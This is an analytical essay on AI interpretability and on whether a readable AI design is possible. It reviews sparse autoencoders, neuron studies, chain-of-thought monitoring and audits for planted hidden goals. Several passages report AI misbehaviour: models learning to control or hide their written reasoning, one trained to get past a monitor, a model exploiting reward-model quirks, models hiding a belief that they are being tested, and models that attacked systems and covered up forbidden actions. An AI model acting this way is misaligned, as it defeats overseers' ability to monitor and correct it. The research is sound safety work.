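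To untangle such overlaps, researchers trained sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that turns the first network's activity into a much longer list of "features" and then tries to rebuild the original activity from the list. Training reduces this total:

loss = (original activity − rebuilt activity)<sup>2</sup> + penalty × total feature activity

The penalty pushes the autoencoder to use only a few features at a time, and many of these features match concepts that people have words for. In the toy example, it might recover the three concepts from the two neurons. The method used to trace how Claude adds 36 and 59 relies on a similar tool to the sparse autoencoder, which predicts a layer's output instead of reconstructing the activity it receives as input.

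In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported its attempts to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests worded unlike the training examples. Classifiers built from a sparse autoencoder's features did worse than a linear probe, which is in effect a perceptron whose inputs are the model's internal activity. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. That December *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a wider change of direction over the previous year, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly.

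These results are stronger evidence against using sparse autoencoders as detectors than against using them for discovery. A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody has to know what to look for. Researchers can easily collect harmful requests, but they have no examples of a superhuman AI's secret plans. Lindsey and colleagues expect that thinking of the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it, particularly as models become more capable.

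Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that the entanglement researchers had been trying to undo mostly did not exist. In his view, a neuron starts by detecting one thing and extends to related things. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He retrained the old image model with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping the same size and training data. After retraining, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

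He also looked at Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, and counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90 per cent of these sides had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He called this a working hypothesis and warned that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing".

That is a serious weakness, since a generous enough reader can find a theme in almost any set of examples. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical follow-up, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the descriptions on another Qwen model. They gave a second AI the description of a neuron and asked whether the neuron would fire on a given passage, and it was right 95 per cent of the time. But the comparison was with random text, which makes the test fairly easy. A judge who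 knows that a neuron detects Colorado only has to notice whether a passage relates to Colorado. In a harder test, their AI agents succeeded in writing text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Other researchers reached similar conclusions by looking at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. They used the Jacobian lens to read what neurons add, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Ayonrinde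 and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since improved the lens by discarding some of its noisiest data. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had found that neurons describe a model's activity as compactly as sparse autoencoders do.

Even when researchers can name a model's parts, there can be too many to follow. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neurons they studied at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. In a reply on LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed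 for each token rose about twentyfold, from 14,000 to 286,000. Someone who spent one second on each neuron would need more than three days for a single token. AI agents could do it much faster, though a person would still have to make sense of their report.

The 2.9 per cent is also an average over ordinary text. A dangerous behaviour that appears once in a million words would hardly change that average, so the discarded activity might still matter for safety.

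Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's inner workings, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review report in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). That is lower than even Yudkowsky and Soares's most pessimistic guess about how far interpretability has come. Neel Nanda called Cammarata's work interesting but not a big change to the overall picture. Hilton and Cammarata could both be roughly right, because Cammarata counted neurons with a recognisable function, while Hilton's figure presumably covers how the neurons work together.

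### Explaining one answer

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In their stand-in for the model, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour the answer Austin. To check this in the real model, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland. The model answered Sacramento. They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have both worked out the answer and remembered it.

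After a line of poetry ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before it wrote the first word of that line. This result surprised the researchers more, because the model predicts one word at a time and they had expected it to improvise the line and look for a rhyme at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found planned words like this in about half the poems they examined.

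Here researchers did read a plan inside a network, though only a plan for a rhyme. Their method satisfactorily explained the model's behavior on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successful cases, and thought that even those explanations captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Some of the difficulty comes from the method itself. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to move information from one word to another, and the stand-in copies the original's attention without explaining it. Researchers can therefore see what information moved, but not why. The stand-in also drifts away from the original when it runs by itself. Ameisen and colleagues built one for a smaller model, and it predicted the same next token in only half of their test cases, which left out the easiest ones. When they study a single prompt, they correct for the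 differences by adding error terms that nobody can interpret.

A complete map of the influences for even a short prompt can contain millions of links. The researchers typically cut the number of points on the map to a tenth and lose only about a fifth of the behaviour it explains, but tens of thousands of links can remain. When the method works, a trained person can often spot the main mechanism in ten minutes and see the overall picture within an hour or two. This is far too slow for checking every answer a popular model gives.

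### Reading the model's own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is much easier to read than a map of features. A person or another AI can check it for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this monitoring a unique opportunity for safety and recommended that companies protect it. They also warned that it was fragile and would miss some misbehaviour.

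Reading a model's written reasoning stops working if the model can do the important thinking without writing it down, or can adjust what it writes to suit the reader. In March 2026, the leading models seemed to have little control over their written reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026). The researchers found this reassuring, since a model that can't shape its reasoning when asked to would probably struggle to hide a plan there.

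By November the outlook was worse. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied what makes models better at solving problems without written reasoning and at controlling the reasoning they do write. Models that had learned to predict text more accurately were better at solving problems silently, and some design changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could increase its control over its written reasoning, as could training on text written by other models. Wang and colleagues called these two abilities imperfect measures of how easily people can monitor a model, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as companies build more intelligent systems.

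The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The accompanying paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

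When a model's written reasoning becomes harder to monitor, companies may be able to slow or reverse the change. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a stage of training that rewards written reasoning for being informative about the model's output. This improved monitoring in all three models they tried it on, each of which had become harder to monitor, in one case because training had taught the model to get past a monitor. The added stage doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to fool one. Yudkowsky had worried that training against a detector of hostile thoughts would teach a model to fool the detector.

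However, reasoning can help a reader predict a model's answer without explaining it. From "I am going to say 95", a reader can predict the answer but learns nothing about how the model reached it. Bakker and Anwar's results suggest that in practice the training does more than make answers predictable, but they don't show whether the training would work on a much more capable model that had a reason to hide something.

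### Certifying a model's goals

In 2023, Sam Marks doubted that anyone could rule out an AI that behaves well only while people are watching. Marks later helped test how well researchers could find a hidden goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted such a goal in a language model. During training, companies often use a second program, called a reward model, to score a chatbot's answers. Marks's team invented some quirks for reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model to exploit them. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what its goal was. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

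This was encouraging, but the investigators had two advantages. They knew there was something to find, and they could search the documents from which the model had learned about the quirks. If a goal arose by accident, no document would describe it.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how this model came to answer "chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. The features for the quirks were active in every conversation, even when the quirks were irrelevant, and suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". But they contributed less to "chocolate" than other routes through the network, which made that answer more likely whenever the subject was food. Part of the goal had become a habit, as hiding nuts is for the squirrel. Someone who read only the model's explicit representations of its goal would therefore have missed much of what drove this answer.

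The researchers warned against exaggerating what their method could do for safety. They thought there was "a very significant likelihood" of missing the computation that mattered, so finding nothing would be only modest evidence that a model was safe. Suppose a model is as likely as not to have a hidden bad goal, and an audit would find such a goal one time in four, though nobody has measured the real rate. If the audit finds nothing, the odds that the model is safe rise from even to 4 to 3, because a model with a bad goal would pass three times in four. If the audit would find 95 per cent of bad goals, the same result raises the odds to 20 to 1. Repeating a weak audit does not help much if it misses the goal for the same reason each time.

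Anthropic has since used a different tool that describes a model's activity in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns a snapshot of the model's activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool to find cases in which Claude's activity reflected a belief that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this.

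A tool that can detect this belief makes ordinary tests more useful, even if it cannot read the AI's goals. But training rewards the first copy only for writing a description that the second can use, whether or not it is true. The researchers checked their findings with independent methods, and anyone relying on the tool for an important decision would have to do the same. The researchers also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents could succeed even without the training data, though somebody had again planted the problem.

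In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in an adjusted model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also studied "unlearning", which is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Reading the neurons exposed this possible problem, which a behavioural test could easily have missed.

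The tools are much worse at the harder task of showing that nothing is wrong. In a 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda argued that people should not expect high confidence from interpretability or from watching behaviour. The tools leave out an unknown amount of what a network computes, so a researcher who finds no deception can't tell whether the model is honest or the tool missed something. Nanda still wanted interpretability as one layer of defence among several. This is more persuasive than treating interpretability as either a cure or a waste of time, since a tool that catches a quarter of problems is well worth having unless people assume a model is safe when the tool finds nothing.

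Amodei was more hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, the 2025 essay in which he admitted how little anyone understands about a model's choices. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027. He imagined something like a brain scan for an AI.

In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had substantially shifted its priorities over the past year, from mainly pursuing a full understanding of how models work towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons included the need to investigate models that had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The change makes sense and may well bring the 2027 goal closer, but detecting most problems is easier than certifying that a model has none. Detecting most problems would help greatly with a chatbot that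 flatters its users, because its makers can fix the remaining faults later. If an AI were too powerful to correct, a single undetected goal could be enough to cause the disaster Yudkowsky describes.

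## Would an AI built by design have been easier to understand?

Opacity counts against neural networks in particular only if somebody could have built a capable AI that was easier to understand. Otherwise, any capable AI would be at least as hard to understand. Yudkowsky's early essays assumed that a clearer design was possible. Nobody has produced one that works, so the evidence is indirect.

### The case that there was no clearer option

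*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 LessWrong post, objected to Yudkowsky's phrase for neural networks and argued that a better alternative to these networks probably could not exist.

The author pointed out that every known general intelligence is a huge network of simple units. Animals on distant branches of the evolutionary tree became clever by evolving larger brains, and birds, which can't have heavy heads, evolved smaller, more tightly packed neurons. Engineers spent decades writing specialised programs for vision, speech and translation, but simple networks outperformed those programs within a few years. The author admitted that this was not proof, since someone might still do for intelligence what Newton did for physics and refute it.

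The evidence from animals is weaker than it looks, because evolution can only modify what it already has. Engineering provides better evidence, because people tried the alternatives and had strong reasons to want them to work.

The author also argued that today's networks are the easiest kind to read. Neurons in a brain fire at their own times, and measuring the strength of one connection can take a great deal of work. A computer stores every weight as a number that people can look up and copy, and it works through the layers in a fixed order. The comparison with brains is surely right, but it covers only the designs that people already know to work.

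The post's most interesting claim is that neural networks are hard to understand because of the subject they learn, and that matrices have little to do with it. A program that predicts text about everything has to represent a good deal about the world. The author was confident that any other kind of program that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would also be very hard to interpret at first.

Arithmetic is a partial counterexample. Addition is simple, yet language models do it with a jumble of overlapping rules, so the complexity there comes from the training. But there is no short, exact account of what makes a joke rude or a face familiar, and the author is probably right about subjects like these.

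Finally, the author used one of Yudkowsky's principles against him. In 2008 Yudkowsky had told an admirer of neural networks that ignorance was a fact about the admirer's state of mind. By the same reasoning, "inscrutable" describes the state of mind of the people looking at the matrices. An astronomer in 1600 might have called Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions inscrutable, but Kepler discovered his laws by studying them.

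This is a good reply to anyone who finds matrices inherently mysterious. It doesn't answer the safety worry, which only requires that the makers don't yet understand the AI when they switch it on. Kepler could spend years studying the tables because the planets posed no danger in the meantime.

### Cyc and the bitter lesson

The longest attempt to build a readable general AI was Cyc, the store of hand-typed facts that Hanson admired. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984, and his team wrote the facts as statements of logic. Lenat (1995) gave examples: you have to be awake to eat, and you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Books seldom state such facts because readers already know them. Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough of them, it would learn the rest by reading and running its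 own experiments.

By 1995, according to the summary of Lenat's paper *CYC*, the team had spent about a hundred person-years and entered roughly a million statements by hand. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a blog post that quotes an essay by Yuxi Liu, gives totals of about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. If the two counts are comparable, Cyc grew by 10,000 statements per person-year before 1995 and by about 15,000 afterwards. If the program had learned to read, the rate would have risen far more. Liu concluded in *Cyc* that there was still no evidence of general intelligence, and that the company's secrecy had made matters worse.

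Cyc remained readable in the sense that it could show how it reached a conclusion. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors would type a request for patients suited to a clinical study and Cyc would give its chain of reasoning for each choice. But reading all 30 million of Cyc's statements at ten seconds each would take a person about 42 years, working eight hours a day and 250 days a year. Even then, the reader would not know what conclusions Cyc might draw by combining them.

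Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thought projects of this kind fail for a general reason. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI because it helps at first and is satisfying, but that progress then levels off and more general methods that can use more computing power overtake theirs. He gave examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He considered the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so he thought people should build in only the methods for discovering those contents, and not even simple ideas about space and objects.

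Sutton's argument is strong against Cyc but much weaker against the AI Yudkowsky wanted. Yudkowsky had also rejected typing in facts, one of the five routes to AI he mocked in 2008, and he expected his AI to learn most of what it knew. Sutton's chess example even supports Yudkowsky a little, because Deep Blue won by search and its programmers could explain all of its code. So a general method that uses a lot of computing power can be readable, at least when it searches instead of learning. But nobody has found a way to do seeing, speaking and most other things people do well by search alone.

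### Who tells the AI that tyres are black?

In August 2025 Steven Byrnes asked LessWrong readers what a readable general AI would look like. His question, *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* (2025), starts from the fact that tyres are usually black.

If programmers write into an AI's source code that tyres are black, they must also add that some tyres are other colours, that muddy ones stop looking black, and so on for everything else in the world, until nobody can understand the code. If they instead leave the AI to learn about tyres for itself, they have written only a learning method. That method might be simple and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, which is still hard to understand.

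One reader answered that a learning method could store its results in a form people understand. The AI might have a billion concepts, but its makers would know where each one was and how the AI used it. Yudkowsky seems to have hoped for something like this, and small Bayesian networks do work this way. But people usually choose the concepts in those networks, and nobody has shown how to keep a program as easy to understand when it invents a billion concepts of its own.

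Another suggestion was that only the AI's values need to be readable. People can't expect to follow all the beliefs of a superhuman AI, which will know many things they don't, but its goals might be short enough to check. However, a goal such as "make people smile" depends on the AI's concepts of people and smiling, which would be in the part nobody can read. Yudkowsky's story of the tiny smiling faces illustrates this problem.

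A more pessimistic reply relied on a theorem by Shane Legg. Roughly, a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex, so no tiny program can learn everything. But a complex program can still be readable, as a long encyclopedia is, so the theorem doesn't prove that opacity was inevitable.

The most useful answer came from a reader who compared AI to secure software. Engineers make software secure by restricting how they write it, rather than writing it any way they like and then trying to prove it safe. The reader illustrated the danger of the second approach with the Collatz problem, in which you repeatedly halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. Starting from 7, the sequence climbs as high as 52 and reaches 1 after 16 steps. When the reader wrote, nobody had proved that every starting number reaches 1.

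A child can follow the Collatz rule, but nobody has proved that it reaches 1 from every starting number. A program can therefore be fully readable and still do things that nobody can rule out. Certifying an AI's behaviour would require a design chosen to make proofs possible, which is a stricter demand than readability.

### Is there a science of intelligence to find?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the hope of a better design in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that people who declare something beyond understanding have usually been wrong. As late as 1903, for example, the physicist Lord Kelvin thought that living things needed a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry.

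They also argue that intelligence is too regular to be just a collection of tricks. Evolution shaped human brains while people were chipping handaxes, yet much the same brains later designed nuclear reactors without growing a special region for it, so something general must be at work. Even damaged minds can be regular, since some people with amnesia repeatedly tell the same joke word for word, which suggests that a stable process produces it.

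Finally, they point to questions about thinking that researchers have already answered. One is why a scientist should prefer Maxwell's equations of electricity to the theory that a witch did it, when the witch sounds simpler. The principle of minimum message length gives an answer:

total length = length of the theory + length of the data once the theory is known

Suppose writing out a set of measurements takes 10,000 bits. Blaming the witch might take only 10 bits, but it predicts nothing about the measurements, so the total is 10,010. The equations might take 1,000 bits and predict the measurements so well that the remaining errors take another 2,000. The total is 3,000, so the equations are the better explanation by this measure.

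This is real progress, but it explains how to judge theories, not how to come up with them. The related Solomonoff prior favours hypotheses that short programs can generate, but no computer can calculate it exactly. There is a very large gap between ideals like this and narrow programs like Deep Blue.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI like ChatGPT to a burning log. Nobody can say which splinter will become the first ember to float away, but chemists understand fire well enough to make and control it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that ChatGPT might stay hard to understand even after decades of study, and they conclude that nobody should try to scale such a system up to superintelligence.

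The analogy is good, and it also shows how much depends on finding another design. Even with a general theory of why training produces intelligence, people might still be unable to find out what goals a particular network has.

MIRI itself tried to find another design. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) announced that it was looking for new foundations for optimisation, "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go", to replace those of gradient descent. By the end of 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress. In a passage quoted in *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* on LessWrong, Soares wrote that the effort had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

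MIRI's three years of work are weak evidence that a readable design is impossible, because MIRI was a small non-profit that expected to spend roughly $7 million in total in 2020. Still, probably few people wanted such a design more than its researchers, and they could not find a promising way to start.

### Models that people can read by design

Other researchers have taken a more modest approach, keeping neural networks and gradient descent but changing the design or training so that people can understand more of the resulting network. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) sorts these designs into five families and finds a drawback in each. Forcing a network to use human concepts, for example, can limit what it is able to represent or require a lot of extra labelling.

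OpenAI researchers accepted an especially large trade-off to make their models easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

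One task was to close quoted text with the matching type of quotation mark. The researchers found one neuron that detected an opening mark and another that distinguished single marks from double ones. A later layer used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end.

They also tested their explanation of a different task, deciding how many brackets should close a list. According to this explanation, the model averaged a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. If so, a very long list should dilute the signal and cause a mistake, and it did. Very long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible label on a neuron.

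But the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers thought sparse models were unlikely ever to match the leading models, and suggested building readable ones up to the level of GPT-3 to learn what to look for in ordinary models.

Most of the individual weights in these models are still hard to explain. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and recorded where the predictions changed. An AI then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered. The rule passed if putting the weight back only where the rule applied restored at least three-quarters of the lost performance, and putting it back everywhere else restored no more than a quarter.

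About 15 per cent of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model reliably passed when tested on new text, as did 10 per cent in a second sparse model. In two ordinary models, 1.5 and 0.4 per cent passed. Sparse training clearly helped, and some of the weights that failed may make sense only together with their neighbours. But about 85 per cent failed in a model built to be readable, and a rule for when a weight matters does not explain what the weight does.

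The start-up Guide Labs has lost much less ability with a different design. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion weights. They drew up a list of more than 33,000 concepts, labelled its training text with them, and added a concept layer just before the output. The score for each possible word is then a sum:

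score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

The model learns the unlabelled concepts on its own. If "Paris" scores 5, 3 might come from labelled concepts such as France, 1.5 from unlabelled ones and 0.5 from the remainder. People can also change what the model writes by turning a concept up or down.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven standard tests, while six ordinary models of similar size scored between 48.2 and 67.3. It did worst on hard mathematics, scoring 8 per cent against 31 for the best of the others. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6 per cent on six tests, against 27.9 to 55.4 for the other models. Those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing, so it is unclear from the scores alone how much of the gap is due to readability. In a fairer comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept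 layer. They estimated that the layer's penalty stays small and fixed as models grow, and concluded that opacity "is not a law of nature".

The design does not fully support that conclusion. A LessWrong post about *Steerling-8B* raised the concern that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look readable even if those concepts had no effect on its decisions. The sum partly answers this concern, because every concept in it affects the output. But the sum explains only the last step. A large network beneath the concept layer determines which concepts are activated, and nobody designed that network to be readable.

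The concept layer supplies about 89 per cent of the output by the researchers' measure, but this includes the unlabelled concepts. The labels are also mostly topics, which might reveal that a model is writing about medicine but are unlikely to reveal a plan to deceive somebody.

### If opacity was inevitable

One reader who replied to Byrnes accepted that opacity was inevitable and concluded that AI should be halted. The reader argued that intelligence has to take in a mass of numbers, weigh many pieces of evidence against each other and produce probabilities, so any system that does it will resemble a giant matrix. Rule-based systems, in this view, fell behind in the 1990s and would not catch up even with decades of work. Since the reader considered opaque systems unpredictable and therefore unsafe, people could either halt AI permanently and worldwide, almost certainly within five to ten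 years, or build something more powerful than themselves and hope that it liked keeping humans as pets.

Another reader objected to "inevitable", arguing that if matrices would probably kill everyone and logic probably wouldn't, people could agree to use logic even though it works worse. The first reader answered that logic would never work at all.

The argument that intelligence must be a giant matrix gives a reason to expect a great many numbers, but it doesn't show that they must be opaque. People can know what a number means, as they do in a Bayesian network. Concluding that an opaque AI is unsafe also requires Yudkowsky's further claims about goals and control.

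Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the race to superintelligence too, but because they believe intelligence can be understood, they hope people would use the time to develop a mature science of it and eventually solve alignment. If this reader is right, there is no such science to wait for, and the halt could never end.
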